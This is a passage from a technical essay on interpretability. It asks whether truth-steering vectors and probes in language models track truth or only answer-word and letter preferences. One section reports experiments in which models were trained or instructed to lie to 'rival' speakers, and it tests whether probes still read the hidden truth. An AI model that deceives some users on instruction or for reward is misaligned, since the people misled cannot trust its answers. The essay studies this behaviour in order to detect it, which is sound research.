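Mistral needs a lot of evidence whichever way the question is worded. Qwen3.5-27B answers No to nearly everything, including whether the action is a mistake, and its evidence threshold is close to zero. Of the 16 models tested this way, four resembled Qwen3.5-27B, and the other twelve remained reluctant after the team removed the preference for one answer word. Values beyond ±3 lie outside the range of the evidence scores, so only their signs are reliable.

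They applied the same split to the four models that had learned to imitate their steered copies. Greater readiness to act should raise the rate of acting under both wordings, while a stronger preference for "Yes" should raise it under the original wording and lower it under the reversed one. In all four models, most of the change was a preference for a word. In Qwen3-8B, the rate rose by 30 points under the original wording and fell by 11 under the reversed one, so about 9 points were a shared change and 20 were a preference for "Yes". In gemma-3-12b, the shared change was about zero.

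However, the models had learned more than this from the imitation. The team also trained two models to imitate a teacher that only favoured "Yes", and compared the results on two benchmarks whose answers never include "Yes". The models that had imitated steering moved their criterion further toward acting, but the Yes-trained version of Qwen3-8B also moved, by about half as much on one benchmark and three quarters as much on the other. A preference for one word can apparently become a broader readiness to act, at least through training.

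The steering direction also depended on the wording. When the team refitted the probe on questions asking whether the action was unwise, the new direction was nearly at right angles to the old one in three Qwen models. A single direction for "readiness to act" would have stayed on the same axis under both wordings.

For truth directions, the equivalent test is to ask both "Is this statement true?" and "Is this statement false?" while adding the same vector, and to split the shift in the same way. The part that reverses between the two questions comes from the answer word. The part that stays the same could be either a lower threshold for accepting claims or a uniform rise in the model's truth verdicts, which this test still can't distinguish.

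### Choosing the control questions

The experimenter still has to choose control questions, and the choice can change the conclusion. Recent experiments on introspection in language models face a similar problem. Researchers inject a vector for a concept, such as bread, and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. A vector that simply made the model say yes would look like successful detection.

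Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked unrelated questions to check whether steering made models say yes more often in general. They found no general rise in yes answers. Lindsey also found that, without any injection, none of Anthropic's production models falsely reported an injected thought in 100 trials. Lederman and Mahowald also asked absurd questions in the same format as the main experiment. They told Qwen3-235B that on half of the trials Donald Trump would inject a thought into a cow's mind, and asked whether he was doing so. Without steering, the model always said no. With steering at the layer and strength they highlight, it said yes in 16 percent of its coherent answers. It also claimed to have hands that it could feel 29 percent of the time.

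In their most awkward control, the steered model read a transcript of another model's conversation and judged whether that model had received an injected thought. The steered model had no evidence either way, yet at many layers it answered yes as often as it did about itself. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the reports at those layers reflect a tendency to say yes to this kind of prompt. They still think detection is real at some other layers, where the model answered yes to the main question much more often than to any control.

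The same vectors barely change answers to "Do penguins live at the North Pole?" but raise yes answers to a nonsense question in the right format. Unrelated questions are therefore a weak control for a truth direction. A better control keeps the template and topic and changes only whether the statement is true, for example by steering "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" in the same prompt.

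Smaller models may have a more general bias toward "Yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares the introspection question with questions whose answer is no, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, at 40 combinations of layer and strength. In the small open models it covers, an increase unrelated to the injected concept entirely explained the higher score for "Yes" on the introspection question.

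Part of the disagreement could come from how researchers measure the shift. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* compares the model's raw scores for the answer words, while other experiments use probabilities or counts of yes answers, which can hide a shift. Suppose a vector adds 2 to the log odds of "yes" on every question. If the model was undecided, the probability of "yes" rises from 50 to 88 percent. If the probability started at 0.01 percent, the same vector raises it only to 0.07 percent. This is a floor effect, where the probability starts so close to zero that a real shift barely shows. A ceiling effect hides the shift in the same way when the model already says yes almost every time.

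*Latent Introspection* (2026) found that injecting a concept changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions whose answer is always yes or always no, and concludes that the injection caused no general bias toward yes. But the probability did shift on confusing questions, where the model had no firm answer, and in some conditions it shifted more than on the introspection questions. The results would look much the same if the vector had pushed every question equally toward yes. The experiment does rule out that any disturbance of that size pushes the model toward yes, because random noise of the same size as the concept vector produced almost no such shift.

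There is direct evidence against this reading for Lederman and Mahowald's two models. They used the logit lens to decode activations at intermediate layers into probabilities for "yes" and "no". On the unrelated questions, steering mostly left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at its normal level or lowered it. If the floor had been hiding a rise in "yes", the ratio should have gone up.

A floor can also make a change in the criterion look like an improvement in sensitivity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a single vector, trained to be always present, that raised detection of injected thoughts by 74.7 percentage points on concepts not seen in training, with no false alarms. If the vector does not affect trials without an injected thought, then its effect depends on the input, and the constant-shift argument fails for it. The paper proposes something similar, a more assertive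 reporting style that appears only under the right conditions.

But a constant shift could produce the same figures. Suppose detection rose from 15 to 90 percent, which takes a change of about 2.3 in c. If the false alarm rate was one in ten million beforehand, the same change would raise it to 0.2 percent, and a hundred trials would most likely contain no false alarms. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need the margins on the trials without an injected thought, where a constant shift would show even if no answer changed.

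Ceilings distort d′ in the opposite direction. In the worked example at c = −3, the model calls all 100 true statements true, and z(1) is infinite. Dong and colleagues handle such cases with a standard correction that adds half an answer to the count and one to the total, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101. With this correction, the steered model, which calls 100 true statements and 96 false ones true, gets a d′ of only about 0.9, against about 2.5 before steering. A reader would wrongly conclude that steering had removed most of the model's discrimination, which the example holds constant. Dong and colleagues met a real ceiling in one of their own tests. Mistral-24B already acted in nearly every case where it should, so after it learned to imitate its steered copy, only false alarms could rise, and accuracy dropped by about ten points.

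Unequal spreads can also distort d′, because the formulas assume that the evidence varies as much among true statements as among false ones. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B's d′ appeared to improve by 0.72 after the same training, while its AUC fell by 0.012. The two kinds of example had different spreads, so just moving the threshold changed the d′ computed from a single pair of rates.

A truth-steering experiment can avoid most of these problems by recording the margin for every statement at several steering strengths and reporting the AUC with the hit and false-alarm rates. If only the answers are available, the strength should be low enough that neither rate is near 0 or 100 percent, and some statements should be hard enough that the unsteered model gets them wrong fairly often. Statements about famous cities are among the least useful because most models label them correctly nearly every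 time.

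## How the direction was built, and which labels it confuses

A truth direction picks up every property that differed between the true and false statements researchers fitted it on. To find out what the vector contains, we have to look at those statements, because hit rates and margins only show how it changes the model's answers.

### What a difference of means picks up

Suppose the model represents each property of a sentence along its own direction. Let u_k be the direction for property k and f_k the strength of that property in a given sentence, so that the activation is roughly the sum of all the terms f_k u_k. The difference-in-means direction is then

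θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = Σ_k (f̄_k⁺ − f̄_k⁻) u_k

where f̄_k⁺ and f̄_k⁻ are the average strengths of property k among the true and the false statements. A property that is equally strong in both groups cancels. Every other property stays in θ, in proportion to the gap.

"The city of Paris is in France" is true. It is also likely text, it joins two names that often appear together, and "yes" is the right reply if someone asks whether it is so. Most false city statements lack all of these properties. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of their city statements correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to the text. A probe built on such data works well as long as these properties accompany truth. But adding θ to the model's activations on a false statement raises all of the properties together, and any one of them could flip the answer.

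Two labels with a correlation of 0.85 still disagree on some examples, such as true statements that are unlikely text, and a fit can use those examples to tell the labels apart. More data of the same kind doesn't help when the labels are aliased, meaning that they agree on every example.

### The ally and the rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu uses a small game to work out what aliasing does to a truth probe. The prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A speaker who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It has to answer in a code that changes on every trial, say "L" for 0 and "K" for 1, so neither letter consistently stands for either value. Under this code, if the flag is 1, an ally should get K and a rival should get L.

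On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same number. A probe trained for the true bit on these trials alone would therefore be identical to one trained for the required answer, because the activations and labels are the same. We can't tell from the fitting data whether the probe detects the true bit or the required answer.

The two readings make opposite predictions on rival trials. Jayabahu scores probes with the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen trial where the bit is 1 gets a higher score than one where the bit is 0. A probe that ranks every trial backwards scores 0. Since the required answer to a rival is the opposite of the bit,

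AUC(truth) = P(score when the bit is 1 > score when the bit is 0)

AUC(required answer) = P(score when the bit is 0 > score when the bit is 1) = 1 − AUC(truth)

with ties counting as half in both lines. The two AUCs therefore sum to exactly one on rival trials. A truth probe that scores close to zero there is an almost perfect probe for the required answer. Without this argument, it would be natural to take such a score as a sign that a deceptive model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

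To test this, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every test trial. The reward was +1 for a true answer to an ally and +1.5 for a false answer to a rival, with penalties for the reverse. At the final layer, the probe fitted only on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. Jayabahu then fitted a second probe for the true bit on ally and rival trials together, where the bit doesn't always match the required answer, and it scored 1.000 on the same activations.

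| Model | Why it deceives rivals | False answers to rivals | Ally-only probe (AUC) | Mixed probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction in the prompt | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other training settings | Reward | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
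| Mistral-7B | Reward | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The mixed probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies. So the comparison shows that the true bit is still readable, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels.

The last two rows are a reason not to read every ally-only probe as an answer probe. These two models learned to give rivals the same value whatever the bit was, so what they told rivals was false about half the time, and their ally-only probes mostly ranked the rival trials by truth. The two Llama models started from the same weights and played the same game, and their training differed only in step size and batch size.

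Testing the probe on more ally trials wouldn't have helped. Jayabahu also gave an untrained Llama-3.1-8B several differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, and compared a probe refitted for each wording with one fitted under a reference wording. For one wording, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986.

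### Steering along both directions

In the early layers the ally-only and mixed directions are nearly parallel. They separate with depth, and by the final layer of the reward-trained models they are more than 50 degrees apart. Jayabahu steered along each direction at the position where the model is about to answer a rival, and measured how often the model told the truth when the bit was 1. The table gives that rate under positive steering minus the rate under equally strong negative steering.

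| Model and layer | Push, relative to a typical activation | Ally-only direction | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive, layer 24 | 0.46 | +98 points | +43 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive, layer 32 | 0.34 | +45 points | +13 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained, layer 32 | 0.27 | +4 points | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, bit not stated in the prompt, layer 32 | 0.35 | +4 points | About 0 |

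The direction that detects truth better has less effect on the answer. Similarly, Ying and colleagues found that their general truth direction detected truth in every domain but steered worse than the specialised ones. A researcher who tries several directions and keeps the one that flips the most answers may therefore well keep the one that also encodes the answer.

The ally-only direction also produced the opposite effects described earlier as a possible sign of answer bias. In Qwen2.5-14B, on a version of the game where the model has to work out the bit, Jayabahu changed the push from about −0.5 to +0.5 times the length of a typical activation. The share of truthful answers rose from 53 to 69 percent when the bit was 1 and fell from 19 to 11 percent when it was 0, so the model said "1" more often in both cases. This could happen because the push made the model believe the bit was 1, which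 it sometimes reported honestly, or because the push simply favoured the answer "1". Jayabahu concludes that the test can't distinguish the two, because it adds the same push on every trial.

Steering the model with allies as well as rivals could help separate a change in belief from a bias toward answering "1". If a model reliably lies to rivals and steering convinces it that the bit is 1, it should answer "1" to an ally and "0" to a rival, whereas a bias would push it toward "1" with both. The steering runs covered only rivals, but one result points toward a bias. The reward-trained Qwen model normally lies to rivals almost every time, but when steered along the ally-only direction with a vector slightly longer than the activation itself, it answered "1" to rivals on every trial where the bit was 1. If steering had made it more certain that the bit was 1, it should have kept lying. This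 result is only suggestive, because steering that strongly can disrupt a model in many ways.

The game has two other limits. The prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may read a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model has concluded. Simple copying is an unlikely explanation in the version where the model must infer the bit from which of two queues is longer. There, the mixed probe on Gemma stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 later, while a stated bit was readable by layer 4. But no model that Jayabahu tested on this inferred version deceived reliably.

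The other limit is that the model may not use a bit that a probe can read. On the reward-trained Gemma model, steering along the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even with steering vectors longer than a typical activation. Jayabahu also deleted a fitted direction from the activations, and behaviour didn't change. But a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly after the deletion, so the unchanged behaviour doesn't show whether the model needs it.

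### Negation and polarity

If ordinary truth data contains only affirmative statements, the label "true" always coincides with "the things named in this sentence belong together". The two labels can differ in negated statements. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" pairs two closely associated names but is false.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes fitted on affirmative sentences often fail on negated ones. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional plane. One direction in it, t_G, tracks truth in general. The other, t_P, is sensitive to polarity, which is whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. The part of the activation that depends on truth is approximately

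τ t_G + τ p t_P

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A difference of means on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, and one on negated statements points along t_G − t_P. If we use the affirmative direction to score negated statements, the true ones beat the false ones by an amount proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

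So the probe works on negated statements if the general part is longer than the polarity-sensitive part, does no better than chance if the two are equally long, and labels true statements false and false statements true if the polarity-sensitive part is longer.

Which of these happens depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lies along each direction. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 0.38 of it and the general one for about 0.1, which fits their finding that early probes invert on negated statements. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, both account for about 0.33. By the middle layers, the general direction dominates. Poulis and colleagues therefore treat the two-dimensional plane as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property.

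Whether a probe carries over to negated statements also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They worked on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that earlier failures came from the models more than from the probes. However, they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, and they tested only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12 or 13, close to where the two directions balance, so some of the failures in that model may be due to the choice of layer.

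The usual way to separate truth from whether a statement is negated is to fit the direction on statements together with their negations. Affirmative statements alone give t_G + t_P and negated ones alone give t_G − t_P, so averaging the two leaves t_G, the part that tracks truth in both. Including negations also weakens the correlation between truth and text probability, because negated statements reverse it. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still gives "France" the highest probability of any country, and Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of −0.63 between truth and text probability on negated city statements.

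This remedy reliably makes probes more accurate on new topics, but its effect on steering is mixed. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding negations to the city statements slightly raised the steering score for false statements. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones should work the same way, but it cut the score from 0.71 to 0.26, which Marks and Tegmark found surprising. One possible explanation is that combining the statements cancelled a part of the vector that had caused much of the steering effect. In the 13B model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so combining the two cancels much of the vector. In the 70B model, they separate along a common direction, and the combined fit steered false statements about as well as "larger than" statements alone (0.66 against 0.67).

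Marks and Tegmark tested their vectors only on affirmative Spanish statements. On those, the general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P agree on which statements are true, so the test can't distinguish a vector that mixes them from t_G alone. Steering negated statements as well would show how much of the effect depends on polarity.

### Opposite day

Unlike negation, a change in what the user wants leaves the statement the same, but it can still invert a truth direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They balanced the set by adding a rewritten version of each question with the opposite correct answer, so that "yes" was factual as often as "no". They read the activation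 at the answer word, once with "Yes" in place and once with "No", and fitted a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers.

The direction worked well until the user in the prompt declared an opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted replies in the prompt complied, for instance by placing all of the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99 to 12 percent, as the game requires. The direction also inverted, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones. It had tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, which in the fitting data was always the factual one.

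Lampinen and colleagues refitted the direction on a mixture of ordinary questions and opposite-day versions of them. To do well on both, a direction must be unaffected by the opposite-day instruction. They then replayed longer conversations through the model, including one in which it describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly normal, but scores for questions about the conversation's topic flipped again. The naive direction behaved much the same way, so including opposite-day questions seems to have made the direction robust to little besides opposite day.

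The model may have changed its judgment about chakras, in which case the direction correctly reflected the change, or the direction may track what suits the role the model is playing. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation. When they had Gemma voice both sides of an argument about whether it is conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories, where the pretence is explicit, changed the scores much less. Gemma's answers also changed, from 78 percent of the chakra questions right in an empty context to none after the conversation.

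To test steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction at the token just before the answer, because at the answer word the model has already answered. This direction predicts whether the answer will be "Yes". Balancing the questions can't separate truth from affirmation at this position, since "yes" is the correct answer exactly when the thing asked about is true. In an empty context, pushing along this direction moved the model toward "yes" on all the questions, whatever the right answer was. The same push moved it toward "no" after the chakra conversation, but still toward "yes" after the conversation about consciousness.

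The reversal is hard to explain with any fixed label, including "a preference for the word yes", because a vector that only raised the score of one word should do so in every conversation. The later layers seem to respond differently to the same change in activations depending on the preceding text, so a vector that lowers the criterion in a short test prompt could raise it in a long chat.

### Fitting across many contexts

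If each new context can expose another label that the direction confuses with truth, an obvious answer is to fit the direction on many contexts at once. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on more than forty datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* and found that the diversity of the data helped more than its volume. This fits the argument above, since a thousand more affirmative city statements would not help separate truth from the labels it is confused with.

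Ying and colleagues prefaced true and false statements with a message asking the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against the request. A probe trained on these examples scored about 0.28 on their five ordinary kinds of truth, far below chance. It had evidently learned largely to detect whether a statement did what the user expected. The probe they trained on every domain at once avoided this problem.

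More than one direction can classify every domain accurately. After fitting their all-domain probe on Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions they obtained are orthogonal to one another, and each classifies every domain accurately, so any of them could be taken for the general truth direction. Steering along them may have different effects, and a good AUC is no reason to prefer one over the others.

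Likewise, fitting on both ally and rival trials in the ally and rival game rules out the possibility that the direction tracks the required answer, but it doesn't prove that the direction tracks truth. It also needs correctly labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have. Randomising the answer code is easier and needs no lies, but it only breaks the link between truth and a particular letter or word. On ally trials with a random code, the true bit and the required answer still match every time.

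Even a harmless instruction changes the fitted direction. Poulis and colleagues compared probes fitted on bare statements with probes fitted after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two directions were nearly perpendicular over much of the model, while probes fitted under differently worded instructions had similar directions. Changing the final punctuation mark didn't explain the difference. The instruction also improved transfer. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to facts about cities with bare statements, but reached an AUC of 0.96 with instructions.

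The question may make the model work out a verdict that it wouldn't otherwise form, or the probe may be detecting the yes or no that the model is about to say. We can't tell which from the AUC alone. A description of a steering vector should therefore include the prompt used to fit it. Marks and Tegmark fitted theirs on bare statements, then added it in a prompt that asks for TRUE or FALSE. The vector clearly had an effect there, but we can't assume that it represented the same thing in both settings.

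A truth direction fitted on easy statements can also fail on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on a two-name version, which the model can solve without counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-name version. A probe trained directly on the five-name version scored 0.82, so the model's activations contained some information about which counts were right, which the direction fitted on easy cases mostly missed.

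### True, false and neither

All of these fits assume that any statement that isn't true is false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, dropped that assumption. They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added a third group about things that don't exist, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. A model can't have learned whether these are true. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false.

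They then trained three separate probes on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. The "is-true" probe separates true statements from all others, and the "is-false" and "is-neither" probes do the same for their own groups. If truth and falsehood were two ends of one line, the is-true and is-false directions would be exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. They were less opposed than that, and least opposed for the probe that generalised best. That probe's pair scored 1.93 on a measure that is close to 1 when two directions lie on a single line and 2 when they are fully independent.

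Some of this result follows from having three groups. Suppose the average activations for true, false and invented statements formed an equilateral triangle. Each probe's direction would then run from the midpoint of the other two corners to its own corner, and any two directions would be 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5. The true and false directions would be exact opposites only if the invented statements fell on the line between the true and false ones. The result is therefore good evidence that these models don't treat an unknown claim as half true, but weaker evidence that truth and falsehood are separate quantities.

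The difference between false and unfamiliar statements matters for steering, because subtracting an is-true direction from a true statement might make the model treat it as either one. The margin can't distinguish these effects when the only options are TRUE and FALSE, but it could be possible to tell them apart by adding a third option such as "cannot tell".

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also ran a steering test that avoids the words "true" and "false". In statements like "The city of Riga is in Latvia", they edited the activation just before the final word, pushing it once each way along the direction being tested. They measured how this changed the log-probability of the correct ending and of random tokens of equal length. Their score, the normalized interaction effect (NIE), is the extra effect on the correct ending compared with the random tokens, divided by the leftover variation in the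 measurements. It differs from Marks and Tegmark's NIE. At the strongest push, their is-true direction scored 0.439, the general direction fitted by Bürger and colleagues' method scored 0.411, and a difference-in-means direction scored 0.155.

A general lean toward saying "TRUE" couldn't produce these scores, but a lean toward likely text could, because the correct country fits the sentence and random tokens almost never do. The score also ignores the sign of the effect, so it doesn't show whether pushing toward "true" made the right ending more or less probable. A stricter test would keep the sign and compare "Latvia" with "Estonia".

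## Changing the answer words

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoided the words "true" and "false" by scoring how a sentence ends. An experimenter can also keep the true-or-false question and change what each answer means, as in the reversed answer code in the first section's table of predictions.

### Holding the vector fixed while the code changes

The experimenter fixes the vector, layer, token position and strength before the test, because retuning them under a new answer code would fit the vector to the new letters. The statement stays the same, and only the instruction changes, from "Answer A if the statement is true and B if it is false" to "Answer A if the statement is false and B if it is true".

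The quantity to record is log P(A) − log P(B), with and without the vector, under both codes. Suppose the vector raises whichever letter means "true" by t relative to the other letter, and raises A by l relative to B whatever the letters mean. The change in the score is then

original code: t + l

reversed code: −t + l

Half the difference between the two changes is t, and half their sum is l. Dong and colleagues use reversed wordings to separate a threshold from a word preference in the same way.

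Given the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", a model might prefer the letter for "false" by 3 under either code. Before steering, its score would be −3 under the original code and +3 under the reversed one. The table shows three invented vectors that each add 4 to the score under the original code.

| Vector | t | l | Original code (A = true) | Reversed code (A = false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
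| Follows the meaning | 4 | 0 | +1, answers A (true) | −1, answers B (true) |
| Follows the letter | 0 | 4 | +1, answers A (true) | +7, answers A (false) |
| Mixed | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1, answers A (true) | +2, answers A (false) |

The three vectors are indistinguishable under the original code. The experimenter should record scores as well as answers, because the mixed vector gives the same answers as the vector that follows the letter, even though most of its push follows the meaning.

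A vector can easily pick up a letter preference if the experimenter fits it on activations from just before the answer, which already contain the letter the model is about to write. If A meant "true" in every fitting prompt, fitting cannot separate the letter from the truth label. Randomising which letter means "true" during fitting, as in the ally and rival game, prevents this. Swapping the letters' meanings afterwards shows whether the vector picked up a letter preference.

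Replacing the answer words with synonyms is a much weaker test. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, optimised vectors on Qwen and Gemma models so that adding one made the model answer "Yes" to false statements and removing it made the model answer "No" to true ones. A single direction switched at least 98.6 percent of the answers in every model. Asking for True or False instead of Yes or No gave the same outcome, and the steered models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein". So the vectors do more than raise the probability of one English word, but a general tendency to affirm would also make "Yes", "True" and "Sí" more likely. The optimisation did little to discourage such a tendency, because the part that protected the model's other behaviour used general instructions, such as requests for a summary, where a greater readiness to say yes would rarely show.

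### Whether the model can follow the new code

A reversed code is informative only if the unsteered model can apply it. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether their own answers to test questions were correct, and varied the code. The table gives the AUC of the models' verdicts, where 0.5 is chance.

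| Answer code | Usual assignment | Reversed assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes / No | 0.788 | 0.617 |
| True / False | 0.779 | 0.593 |
| A / B | 0.744 | 0.726 |

The models handle swapped letters well but do badly with a code in which "False" means correct. If a model ignores that code and still writes "True" for statements it judges true, a vector that changes its judgment would seem only to promote the word "True". Letters are therefore safer for a truth-steering experiment, as long as the experimenter checks that the unsteered model answers correctly under both letter assignments.

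When the answer words change, the models' internal judgment degrades less than their answers do. Jang and colleagues fitted a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers under the ordinary Yes/No code. The direction scored 0.815 under that code and 0.640 when "No" meant correct. They then ran the same inputs under different instructions and took the differences between the activations. Because only the instructions changed, these differences mostly reflect how the model has to express its answer. They were concentrated in about eight directions, and removing those from the fitted direction brought the lower score back up to 0.781. The interference arises late in the network, since the original direction worked equally well under both codes halfway through the layers and the scores separated only from about three quarters of the way through.

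Jang and colleagues also steered with the original Yes/No direction. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a recoding test of a truth direction. They added the direction three quarters of the way up the model and measured how much each unit of strength raised the answer meaning "correct" relative to the one meaning "incorrect". The effect was 2.39 under Yes/No, 1.30 when A meant correct and 0.46 when B did. Directions fitted to shuffled labels had almost no effect. By the formulas above, t is 0.88 and l is 0.42, so about two thirds of the effect under the A/B code followed the meaning and the rest raised the letter A whatever it meant.

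The proportions depend on the layer. Halfway through the layers, the two letter codes gave effects of 0.61 and 0.49, which came almost entirely from meaning. Nine tenths of the way through, the effect when B meant correct was −0.16, so the vector pushed slightly toward the wrong answer. The model's actual answers changed little throughout. Going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 points under Yes/No and by 2.7 points when B meant correct. Jang and colleagues did not steer with the cleaned direction, which would be the natural next experiment.

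### Three labels and six codes

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recoding test, on judgments about social norms. Its main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The options in the prompt were A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected.

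They recorded activations at the last token before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the model, and subtracted the average for one label from the average for another to get a vector. They repeated this for three pairs of labels in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. They then kept these vectors fixed and asked the models about new items under all six ways of assigning the three labels to A, B and C.

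Each run has two scores, a letter effect and a meaning effect. For example, the vector from taboo to expected was fitted when A meant "taboo" and C meant "expected", so its letter effect is how far it raises C over A. Its meaning effect is how far it raises whichever letter now means "expected" over whichever letter now means "taboo". The table averages both effects over the four models and three pairs, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

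| A | B | C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taboo | normal | expected (the fitting code) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected | taboo | normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal | expected | taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal | taboo | expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo | expected | normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected | normal | taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The letter effect is larger under every new code. Under the code in the third row, a vector meant to move the model from "taboo" toward "expected" pushes it toward C, which now means "taboo".

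The vector could still carry information about norms despite the negative numbers. A simple additive model separates the letter part from the meaning part. Suppose the vector raises the target's old letter by x/2 and lowers the source's old letter by x/2. Suppose it also raises the letter that now carries the target's meaning by y/2 and lowers the one that now carries the source's meaning by y/2. When all three labels have moved to new letters, as in the second and third rows, the letter effect is x − y/2 and the meaning effect is y − x/2. When two labels have traded places and the third has stayed, the cross terms cancel over the three pairs of labels, and the two effects are x and y.

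Solving for each of the five new codes gives averages of about 3.6 for x and 1.0 for y. Their sum, 4.6, matches the effect under the fitting code. So nearly four fifths of the apparent steering toward a norm was a push toward a letter. The estimate is rough, since y ranges from 0.02 to 2.18 across the five codes.

Gao and colleagues also replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 and shuffled the order of the options, which gave 108 combinations. This separates a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, such as the bottom of the list. For each model, the next table averages over the combinations it showed it could follow.

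| Model | Meaning effect | Letter effect | Effect of the option's position in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The letter effect here includes some carry-over from C to the new symbols, Z or 3, but this was much weaker than the original effect. In Mistral, the letter effect was 4.68 with A/B/C, 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. Qwen is the exception in the table because its vectors mostly followed the meaning.

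The letter effect was still larger, by about the same amount, when Gao and colleagues kept only the items that a model labelled correctly under all six codes. This check addresses the possibility that the models had too weak a grasp of the norms to have much judgment for a vector to move. Without steering, the models labelled 47 to 51 percent of the items correctly, where guessing would give 33 percent.

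### The part of the vector that does the work

To find out which part of the vector produced the letter effect, Gao and colleagues computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' scores for many prompts. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation most favours one letter over the other. Depending on the model, 4 to 16 directions captured over 90 percent of the squared length of these gradients. Gao and colleagues then split each steering vector into the part lying in those directions and the remainder.

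The first part has only 15.4 percent of the vector's squared norm, or about 39 percent of its length, but by itself it kept 96.3 percent of the letter effect. The remainder kept 1.0 percent, and scaling it up to the original vector's length didn't help.

This is not very surprising, because the effect of a small push v is g · v, where g is the gradient, and the chosen directions contain nearly all of g. Projecting a vector onto these directions would keep most of its effect on the letters even if the vector changed the model's judgment, since a changed judgment also has to affect the letters. The meaning effect of the remainder is more informative. It was 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the full vector, whose letter effect was 0.215 on the same probability scale. So removing the part that moves the letters did not uncover a cleaner vector for the judgment itself.

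As a control, Gao and colleagues built a vector directly from the gradients for the letters, without using any difference between taboo and expected behaviour. It produced the same pattern as the original vectors, with a letter effect nearly twice as large, which strengthens the case for a letter preference.

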